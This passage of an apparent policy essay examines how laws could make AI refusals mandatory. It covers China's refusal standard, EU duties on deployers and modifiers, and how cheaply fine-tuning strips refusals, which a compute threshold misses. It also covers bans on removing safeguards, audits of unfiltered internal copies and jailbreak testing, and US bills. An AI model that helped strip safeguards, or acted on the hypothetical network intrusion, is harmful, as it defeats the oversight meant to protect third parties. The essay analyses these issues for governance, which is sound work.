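The limit on wrong refusals is sensible, and Western rules lack one. Without it, a provider could pass by making the model refuse every question on a sensitive subject. The permitted questions include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these topics in an approved way. On the targetedness ratio that Anderljung and Hazell propose, a model that only just passes scores 19, because it blocks 95% of the forbidden questions and 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions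 are deliberately borderline, and a 5% refusal rate would be very high for ordinary traffic.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The questions that a model must refuse come from two of these groups, discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". The second contains most of the political content, including incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image, and threats to national unity. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which many other governments restrict too. The list has no separate heading for computer intrusion or biological weapons.

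These tests show that a state can write a numerical refusal rate into its rules and that companies can meet it. They are weak evidence that the refusals would hold up against someone determined to misuse the model, because the provider writes its own test questions and a model that refuses 95% of plainly worded requests may still comply when jailbroken.

China's standard is also the best example of the danger that a state will use a shared constraint for censorship. A filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent can also block criticism of the government, and once every developer has to install one, the state only needs to change the list of what it blocks. Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal tries to limit this danger by basing its list on internationally agreed rights. The EU's ban is partly protected because courts can test it against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Neither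 protection would help much in a country whose courts cannot overrule its government.

### What the laws demand of operators

The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and most operators fit that definition. Very few of these laws require anything of Marlow's managers if they order the break-in.

| Rules | What Marlow must do as an operator |
|---|---|
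| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing, unless it trains a leading model itself |
| EU duties on models with systemic risk | Nothing, unless it becomes the provider of such a model |
| EU rules on high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Not use a system to make the forbidden material |
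| China's rules on public AI services | Nothing, if it uses the system only internally |

The EU's rules on high-risk systems come closest to a general duty on operators. They cover AI systems that are safety components of regulated products, and systems intended for use in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Preparing a bid for pumps falls outside those areas. But under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded the high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Marlow's agent might count as high-risk even though nobody at Marlow uses it in any of those areas.

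Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap even where these rules apply. Deployers must take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions, and the Act forbids a few specific abuses, such as harmful manipulation. But the Act does not require deployers to anticipate or prevent new malicious uses of an agent, such as hijacking or repurposing it. The detailed duties to prevent misuse fall on the developer of the underlying model, which usually can't see how Marlow has set up its agent or what Marlow has connected it to.

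This gap matters most when the operator is careless. If a customer manipulates Marlow's help desk into attacking Tessel, a duty on Marlow to foresee and block such misuse might prevent the attack. The duty would add little if Marlow's managers wanted the break-in themselves, because the existing law against computer intrusion already gives them stronger reasons not to do it.

The Act's security requirement has a similar limit. Providers must make high-risk systems resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter how the systems work. Marlow is an authorised customer, so a system could meet this requirement and still do whatever Marlow's managers ask. When managing risks, the provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include a customer ordering a crime. But the provider judges which misuse is foreseeable and what to do about it.

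A duty not to disable safeguards would be more useful against a deliberate misuser. To convict Marlow's managers of ordering the break-in, a prosecutor has to show what they intended, and people who delegate wrongdoing tend to keep their instructions vague. It would often be easier to show that they removed a filter or installed a copy of a model that doesn't refuse requests. But security researchers and other honest users remove safeguards too, so the law would need to exempt them, and Marlow would probably claim the exemption.

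The preamble to the EU's new ban mentions deployers who circumvent a provider's safeguards, but they break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material. Someone who removes the filter from an image generator and then makes only lawful pictures has not broken it. If they pass the altered system on to others, they may take on a provider's duties.

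## Legal duties of those who modify a model

A law that binds only the original developer does not apply to someone who later retrains the model. Suppose the law requires developers to train their models to refuse to break into computer networks. A developer complies and publishes the model's weights. Another company then fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing, and the modified model breaks into someone else's network. That company's managers have committed a computer crime, but nobody has broken the law on constraints, because the developer trained the model as required and the company had no duty to keep the refusal in place.

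Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this could leave a major gap in regulation. There are also many modifiers. When the paper was written, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Most modifiers presumably want something like a better medical or legal assistant, so a rule aimed at Marlow's managers will also apply to thousands of people with no criminal intent.

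A legislature could try to close the gap in at least six ways.

| Rule | Who it catches | Who escapes | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | Companies that alter models openly | Anonymous modifiers, and people who only use an altered copy | That the change was large or risky enough to trigger the duty |
| Duty on the original developer to anticipate changes | The developer | The modifier | That the developer could have foreseen the change and guarded against it |
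| Licence terms | Customers with a contract | Thieves, and downloaders nobody can trace | That the customer broke a term |
| Liability for harm | Modifiers with a known name and some money | Anonymous or bankrupt modifiers | Carelessness, and that it caused the harm |
| Ban on removing safeguards | Anyone who knowingly removes one | People abroad, and people who only use an altered copy | That a safeguard has gone, who removed it, and that they knew |
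| Duties on hosting sites | Sites that offer altered models | Private exchanges and foreign sites | Usually, that the site knew what it was offering |

### The EU's one-third line

The EU's AI Act accepts that someone can modify a model into a new one, but does not specify how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model, and takes on a developer's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original. This threshold appears not to have changed since, as the law firm CMS still gave it in its guide *General-purpose AI models* in June 2026.

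The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. It uses a share instead of a fixed number because retraining a large model takes more computing than retraining a small one on the same data.

A modifier whose change exceeds the threshold must document the change and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks.

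The threshold applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much computing it uses. When a customer uses a fine-tuning service, it may be unclear who the modifier is. The Commission decides case by case and considers who controls the weights, so if Marlow orders a fine-tuned copy that stays on the developer's servers, the developer may count as the modifier.

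If a modification falls below the threshold, it isn't clear who is responsible for the altered model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original developer, with a likely exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original developer what they have done, so the developer may be responsible for a change it doesn't know about.

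### What a compute line can detect

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The one-third threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. If Marlow uses 10²⁰ operations to modify the model, that is 1/100,000 of the threshold.

Marlow could probably manage with far less computation. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 10²⁰ operations would train a model with 100 billion weights on about 170 million tokens. Training it on a thousand examples of 500 tokens each would take only 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than one 30-millionth of the threshold. Researchers have undone safety training with as few as ten examples.

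The longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering experiment used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the same estimate and cost roughly $100 in chip rental. At that rate, 10²⁰ operations would cost about $800 and 10²⁵ about $80 million. Someone who only wants to remove a model's refusals would not spend enough to reach the threshold.

If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of the Act's general threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Marlow's modification would still use less than 1/30,000 of that amount. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the general threshold, which could change this substitute threshold too, but no plausible revision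 would lower it enough to cover small-scale fine-tuning.

The line can also miss large gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model. Most of the methods improved test results more than a fivefold increase in the computing power used for training would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Giving an agent better tools may require no training at all.

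A compute threshold can identify a company that puts someone else's model through tens of millions of dollars' worth of further training. Such a company is close to being a developer itself, so it makes sense to treat it as one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today, but expects more as modifiers use more compute. The threshold measures the amount of training rather than its effect, so a modifier who used slightly more than 10²⁵ operations to improve a model's Portuguese would cross it.

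A modifier might also stay below the threshold by training in stages. Four rounds that each used a tenth of the original model's training compute would total 40%, but the guidelines don't specify whether to count them together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case regulators add the rounds together.

The one-third share of computing is only an indicator, so the European Commission could argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing that takes. But the Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one-third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

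Even if the Commission won that argument, Marlow might not count as a provider, because a provider must also place the model on the market. Publishing an altered model for download can count as doing so, and so can some internal uses, such as those essential to a service for customers. Running a private copy for one break-in probably would not.

### Asking about safeguards instead of computing

Williams and colleagues sketch a test that would cover cheap modifications, but only to models the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if they knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly, or if they made any other change that they had reason to believe could create an unacceptable risk. A warning from the original developer could be such a reason.

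The modifier would have to register with the authorities and explain what they changed and what they planned to do with the model. They would also have to show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that new precautions addressed the added risk. For example, a security company that removed some of a model's refusals could keep the altered model on a closed network.

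This test would cover Marlow, but Marlow would not register. To punish it for failing to register, a prosecutor would have to show that its managers knew they were altering a safeguard. A fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 60% would not prove this on its own, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals. A training set full of examples in which the agent accepts intrusion jobs would be much better evidence, if investigators could find it.

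Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, then adding duties on modifiers if altered models continue to cause harm. They worry about the cost to start-ups and about regulators having too many companies to supervise. These are good reasons to delay a registration scheme, but weaker reasons to delay a narrow rule against knowingly removing safeguards, which would cost most honest modifiers very little.

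Aviation applies the same idea strictly. A company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires showing that the whole aircraft is still safe with them. Minor changes face lighter checks. But an aircraft is hard to hide and needs official papers to fly, while Marlow can run an altered model on a private server without anyone inspecting it.

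### Making the original developer anticipate changes

Original developers are easier to regulate than modifiers because there are few of them and the authorities know who they are. The law could require their risk assessments to cover how others might modify a model. Developers could test altered versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and leave a margin for improvements that modifiers might make. They could also check customers before letting them fine-tune a model. EU law already similarly requires companies that sell chemicals usable in explosives to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases.

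A developer can carry out these duties for a hosted model, and a regulator could check the developer's records to see whether it had. For an open-weight model, the duties mostly affect the decision to publish the weights.

*How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) goes further and proposes pausing all new open-weight releases until removing a model's safeguards is no longer significantly easier or cheaper than training a similar model. In the example above, the modification costs about $800, while training the original would cost about $240 million at the same rate. No open-weight model that relies on refusals would pass this test, so the pause would amount to an indefinite ban. Harris accepts that not all open-weight models are dangerous and favours thresholds, which would at least exempt the smaller ones.

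A duty on the developer alone also has drawbacks. Williams and colleagues point out that a cautious developer might forbid all modification, or watch its customers much more closely than they would like. A developer might also evade the duty by setting up a subsidiary to do the training that the law forbids the parent to do. If Marlow gets around the developer's precautions, the regulator still has no power over Marlow.

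### Licence terms

A developer can pass duties by contract to whoever modifies its model. Orrick recommends that developers require customers to report modifications, submit to audits and pay any fines the developer incurs because of their changes. It also suggests limiting the kinds of fine-tuning allowed. A customer with a reputation to protect would probably comply. If one doesn't, the developer only has to prove a breach of contract, not harm.

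Terms against removing a model's refusals are harder to combine with open-source licences. The EU exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, but only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict use in dangerous areas, but a term against removing refusals restricts modification, so the developer might lose the exemption by adding it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption anyway, so their developers have no exemption to lose.

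California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, makes one such licence term compulsory for providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. These providers must build in hidden marks that identify images, video and audio as AI-made, and their contracts must require licensees to keep the system able to add these marks. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A provider that breaks the Act risks a penalty of $5,000 per violation, while a licensee that keeps using the system after that risks a court order and the other side's legal costs. A 2025 amendment set August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

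The same mechanism could protect a model's refusals. Under such a rule, if Marlow had licensed a model and removed its refusals, the developer would have to revoke the licence as soon as it found out. But the Californian rule depends on what the provider knows, and a developer may never find out what a customer does on the customer's own machines.

Licences are even less effective against anonymous downloaders. A criminal who is prepared to break into a company's network won't be deterred by breaching a licence. Harris describes how Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and someone then published "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features. One of his students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes.

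### Liability for harm

Tort law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly or deliberately cause, already applies in principle to people who modify models. Tessel could sue Marlow over the break-in without any special law on AI. It is less clear whether Tessel could also recover money from a stranger who had removed the model's refusals and published the version Marlow found.

Tessel would have to show that the stranger failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Tessel might not even know which model the intruder used. The stranger could also argue that Marlow would otherwise have used another altered model, and that might well be true. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing specific harm, and suggest that this may be partly because causation is hard to prove.

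Courts or legislatures could make it easier for injured parties to win by presuming that a modifier who removed a safeguard was responsible unless the modifier proved otherwise. Suppose an injured party lost $20 million and has a 5% chance of proving its case. The modifier's expected liability is $1 million. If the presumption raised the chance to 40%, the expected liability would be $8 million. That might deter a company, but not someone who publishes under a false name or has no money.

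Harris would also hold original developers liable for misuse they could reasonably foresee. Anyone who publishes a capable model's weights can foresee that somebody will remove its refusals, because this nearly always happens. Developers would therefore have to insure against what strangers do with their models, and some would stop publishing weights. Contracts can also shift the cost, since either party can promise to cover the other's liability.

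### Banning the removal of safeguards

A ban on removing a model's refusals would make the removal itself an offence, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a break-in or link the altered model to one. An investigator could check for this by running the same requests through the original and altered models. The prosecutor would still need to prove who removed the refusals and that they did so knowingly, and honest testers would need an exemption.

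The US ban on tampering with vehicle emission controls is a useful comparison because the government has measured how often people break it. The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls after the vehicle is sold. It also forbids anyone to make, sell or install parts designed to defeat those controls if they know or should know what the parts are for.

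In 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, around 15% of the diesel pickups originally built with them. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of fine particles. The EPA compared the effect on air quality to putting 9 million more unaltered trucks on the road, or about 16 for each altered truck. The other 85% of these pickups kept their controls, though many of their owners would probably have kept them without a ban.

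The EPA has concentrated on companies that make and sell the parts, since one seller can supply thousands of trucks. But in January 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, although the statute hadn't changed and civil penalties remained available. A government could likewise drop criminal cases over altered AI models without changing the law.

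The comparison fails in one important respect, because altered models can be copied. Altering 550,000 trucks takes 550,000 sets of parts or software and someone to install each one, whereas one person can alter a model once and 550,000 others can copy the result at no cost. A ban that deterred 99% of the people who would otherwise alter trucks would eliminate nearly all the extra pollution, but a ban that deterred 99% of the people able to alter a model would leave 1% who could still supply everyone else. Altered models are also harder to count, because free copies leave no sales records.

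A ban on removal alone would therefore miss most users of altered models, including Marlow if it downloaded one ready-made. The law could also forbid publishing or possessing altered models. Williams and colleagues mention a narrow example, the offence in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own such a model. A general model that no longer refuses requests has many lawful uses, so a ban on possessing one would be much harder to justify.

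### Sites that host altered models

Sites that offer models for download are the nearest equivalent to the companies that sell truck parts. Harris gives the example of GPT-4Chan, which its creator made by training an open-weight model to produce hate speech. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere.

California's 2025 amendment also prohibits these sites, starting in January 2027, from knowingly offering generative AI systems that fail to add the marks the Act requires. A site that never checks its uploads could plausibly claim it didn't know. The law could instead require large sites to test uploads for missing safeguards. If a basic test cost $5 per model, checking 900,000 models would cost $4.5 million. A large site could probably afford this, but a hobbyist could not.

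Testing would catch models that openly comply with harmful requests but miss those that comply only after a secret cue. Modifiers could also avoid testing by publishing only their changes to the weights, which others could then combine with the original model. Removing altered models from the main sites would still make them harder to get. Marlow's managers would have to find an obscure site and trust a file from a stranger, though people already planning a break-in might accept that risk.

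## Licences, audits and courts

Under a law that requires models to refuse break-ins, someone has to decide whether scanning Tessel's network already counts as one, and someone has to test whether a developer's model refuses to do it. Someone also needs the power to stop the release of a model that fails, and developers need somewhere to appeal the result. Proposals differ mainly in who holds these powers and whether they use them before or after the public gets the model.

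### Licensing schemes

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes three building blocks for regulating highly capable models. The first is a process for writing safety standards that involves people outside government and can revise the standards quickly. The second is visibility for regulators through registration, reporting duties and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make developers comply, because Anderljung and colleagues doubt that voluntary certification would be enough.

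A government could punish developers that break the standards, or it could require a licence to deploy a model and possibly to train one. A developer that needs a licence can't lawfully release a model until the regulator is satisfied. If the government relies on punishment instead, a developer can release a model that will break into someone else's network and pay the fine afterwards.

Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers assess each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and choose safeguards based on the results. Developers would repeat the assessment if they learned something important about the model after release. A regulator could then license models that are good at computer intrusion only if they have a working filter against it, which would make the filter a shared constraint.

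ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes a fuller scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. An independent American agency would issue three kinds of licence. The president would nominate its commissioners, and the Senate would confirm them.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Submit plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures |
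| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that run above 10¹⁷ operations per second | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Declare the purpose and sector of the application |

Marlow would probably need an application licence for its agent, and would presumably declare that the agent prepares bids. The declaration wouldn't prevent the break-in, but it would let a prosecutor show that the agent had worked outside its declared purpose, which is easier than proving what the managers intended.

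The compute licence would cover sites with as few as about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a combined theoretical peak of 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than three years. The low threshold makes it harder to avoid a licence by splitting a run across sites, although ten sites just below the threshold could together finish a run of that size in about four months.

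The agency would also ban some capabilities, even in models too small to need a training licence. Under one ban, an AI system could not reach outside networks, even with permission, if the agency considered the access unsafe. This ban would cover Marlow's break-in and perhaps also the work of a tester Tessel had hired. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. ControlAI doesn't describe a way to appeal, though American companies can generally challenge an agency's decisions in federal court.

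### Objections to prior approval

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest thing to a licence in Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before the developer could release it. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

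Ball's worry about delay is reasonable, and delay can also make people less safe. If someone publishes a jailbreak and the developer needs 30 days to get a repaired filter approved, the flaw stays open all that time. A sensible scheme would let developers tighten their safeguards without prior approval. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble an existing licence and add no significant capability, which should cover most routine updates.

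Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge an application. ControlAI's proposed agency would be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration is, and could use the money to hire better engineers. But an agency that depends on a handful of companies for its budget has a reason to keep them happy. The agency could instead use outside testers and make only the final decision itself, though it would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad test.

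Licences can protect established companies because much of the cost is fixed. If applying for a licence costs $5 million, that is 0.5% of a $1 billion project but half of a $10 million one. A high threshold mostly solves this problem for training licences. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $80 million, so applying for a licence would add about 6%. Licences for applications are harder to defend because every small firm that builds on a licensed model would need one.

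The US constitution may also limit licensing. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning laws that require permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that publishing weights deserves the same protection. The government could reply that people read source code to learn how a program works, while weights are useful mainly for running the model. In 2025, *Reason* magazine described free-speech protection for AI companies as legally ambiguous.

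A licence for an agent that acts on other people's computers would be easier to defend, because breaking into a network is conduct and only incidentally speech. A licensing law would also be more likely to survive a court challenge if it met the procedural conditions the Supreme Court set in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and a burden of proof that falls on the censor. These conditions would address part of the complaint about delay.

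### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies. Annual spending on AI research or computing, for example, could trigger a company's duties. They point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change quickly.

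One objection to model-based rules is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That year, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it uses more computing on each answer. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

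Counting the operations is also difficult. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The model crosses the 10²⁶ line only if the law counts both. Failed training runs raise the same problem, and a model that goes on learning after release might never have a final total. Two states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the line.

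For shared constraints, the main advantage of regulating the company is that a duty can cover everything it does with its models, so it can't escape the duty by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. But a company that spends too little to be covered may still distil a capable model from someone else's, and Marlow, which does no AI research, would have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for other kinds of rule and take no position on what the large companies should have to do. A legislature could therefore require audits only of the biggest spenders but ban a particular act for every provider, as the EU does with sexual deepfakes.

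### What an auditor would have to see

An auditor with an ordinary account can test only the public service. The auditor would need much more access to confirm that the constraint also applies to favoured customers and the developer's own staff.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Whether customers get the model that passed the test | Fingerprints of the weights and filter settings, compared with the live servers without warning |
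| Which safeguard stops a request | The full system, and a version with the filters off |
| Who is exempt | A list of customers with fewer safeguards, and the reason for each exemption |
| Whether fine-tuned copies still refuse | The chance to test a random sample of them |
| Whether staff bypass the filters | A list of internal copies, records of who used them and for what, and computing records to check the list against |

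A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. The auditor can therefore check that two copies match without taking the weights away, which matters because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the auditor runs more tests. If a model complies with 1% of jailbreak attempts, an auditor who makes 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. To be equally sure of catching a failure rate of 0.1%, the auditor has to make about 3,000. The result also applies only to attempts like those in the test. A jailbreak that nobody tried might work every time, so the auditor also needs skilled attackers and several weeks to look for new ones.

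Internal use is harder to check. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 internal copies of a model, ten of them without filters. An auditor who inspects 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and inspecting 200 raises the chance to nearly 90%. If the developer leaves those ten off the list, the auditor will miss them even after inspecting every listed copy. Computing records help reveal unlisted copies because running a large model for weeks uses chips that the developer must account for.

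Some unfiltered copies will be used for good purposes, such as safety research. The law would have to define which purposes it allows, and the auditor would have to check the records against them. If staff record a use as a "security test", the auditor should be able to ask which system they tested and who owned it. Auditors would have to read confidential material to do this, so they would need strict duties of secrecy, with an exception for reporting violations to the regulator.

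Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models. She warns in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, partly because the reasons for their behaviour are harder to understand. This is a bigger problem for audits of those reasons than for audits of a model's safeguards, because an auditor can establish that a filter is running and blocks break-ins without knowing why the model attempted one.

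### Who the auditors are

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the contract to a lenient one. A law can forbid payments that depend on the result, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. It would be safer if the regulator assigned auditors and developers paid for audits through a common fund.

California legislators have tried to regulate AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 set up a public register of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. A register can help expose bad auditors, but auditors also need a legal right to see internal records. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

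At the federal level, audits are voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Donald Trump. Associated Press reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation. A company that limited its auditor's access would break a promise to the president, and could be embarrassed, but would face no legal penalty. The same promise would be binding if a large developer included it in the safety plan that California requires it to publish.

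### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, has the most detailed provisions for testing and stopping models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards that total, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by training in stages.

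The bill combines this threshold with triggers based on the company's size. As BillTrack50 summarises it, developers with substantial revenue and AI spending would publish a safety plan and pay for annual audits of whether they followed it. The very largest would also face continuing assessments by licensed private verifiers, who would judge whether the plan was good enough. These assessments could do more than the annual audits to create a shared constraint, because a verifier could reject a plan that lacked a filter that every rival used.

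The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one in internal use. A provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, according to PolicyRisk. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a fine of $1 million a day, which is less than 2% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

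Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

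Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found a risk covered by the bill would have 72 hours to report it, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

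| | ControlAI's scheme | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The agency and its board | Each developer, in its own plan | Each developer, in its own plan |
| Who checks | The agency | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Registered evaluators |
| Who can stop a model | The agency or its board | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
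| Who reviews the decision | Not specified | A hearing, then the federal courts | A court makes the decision from the start |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes the critics' case against the draft bill. The threshold for government action is very high, harms such as AI-powered fraud don't count, and only one department could seek a halt, under a president who favours self-regulation. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

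The criticism of the threshold is strongest for misuse made up of many small incidents. If a model helped with 10,000 thefts of $200,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold. The government could halt the model only if a court added the thefts together. However, Mother Jones goes too far in concluding that the government could not regulate a model below the threshold. The threshold limits only the power to halt a model, and the draft would still require developers to publish safety plans, submit to evaluations and report serious incidents.

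Anthropic has a direct interest in who can suspend AI models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that export restrictions cut off access to two Anthropic models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. The draft would bar every federal department except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets federal officials restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. Both rules would protect developers from arbitrary shutdowns, but would leave no substitute if the Commerce Department failed to act.

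Three other proposals address safeguards more directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a plan by Senator Mark Warner to prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. This resembles the American ban on parts that defeat a truck's emission controls. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who disable technical safeguards. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. A developer can shut down a model it hosts, but not the copy that Marlow has downloaded.

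Any of these bills would have to get past Trump, who dislikes measures that might slow the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would still take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December.

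### A convention and its courts

The United Nations could oversee the rights convention that Bajgar and Horenovsky propose, or a smaller group of countries could start it and let others join. Each member would then pass national laws that hold both manufacturers and operators accountable, so both Marlow and the developer would have duties.

National courts would hear most cases, perhaps with specialised judges. A new international agency would monitor AI systems and run a hierarchy of commissions, the lowest of which might be national bodies. A lower commission could ask a higher one about a new question of principle, much as national courts in the EU consult the European Court of Justice. Disputes would reach the international level mainly when a country seemed to be breaking the convention or failing to enforce it.

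Developers would also train their systems to predict the courts' judgments. If Marlow's agent broke into Tessel's network and Tessel sued, the judgment would become a new training example.

Courts decide far too few cases to train a model, so Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private firms to supply most of the examples. These firms would judge imagined situations much as a law firm advises a client on whether a plan is legal. Suppose a firm labels a million situations and gets 2% of them wrong. The model then learns from 20,000 mistakes, and if developers prefer permissive systems, the firm has a reason to make its mistakes in their favour. A regulator could have the official adjudicators check a random sample of 1,000 labels, which would contain about 20 errors, and see whether those errors were all in the same direction.

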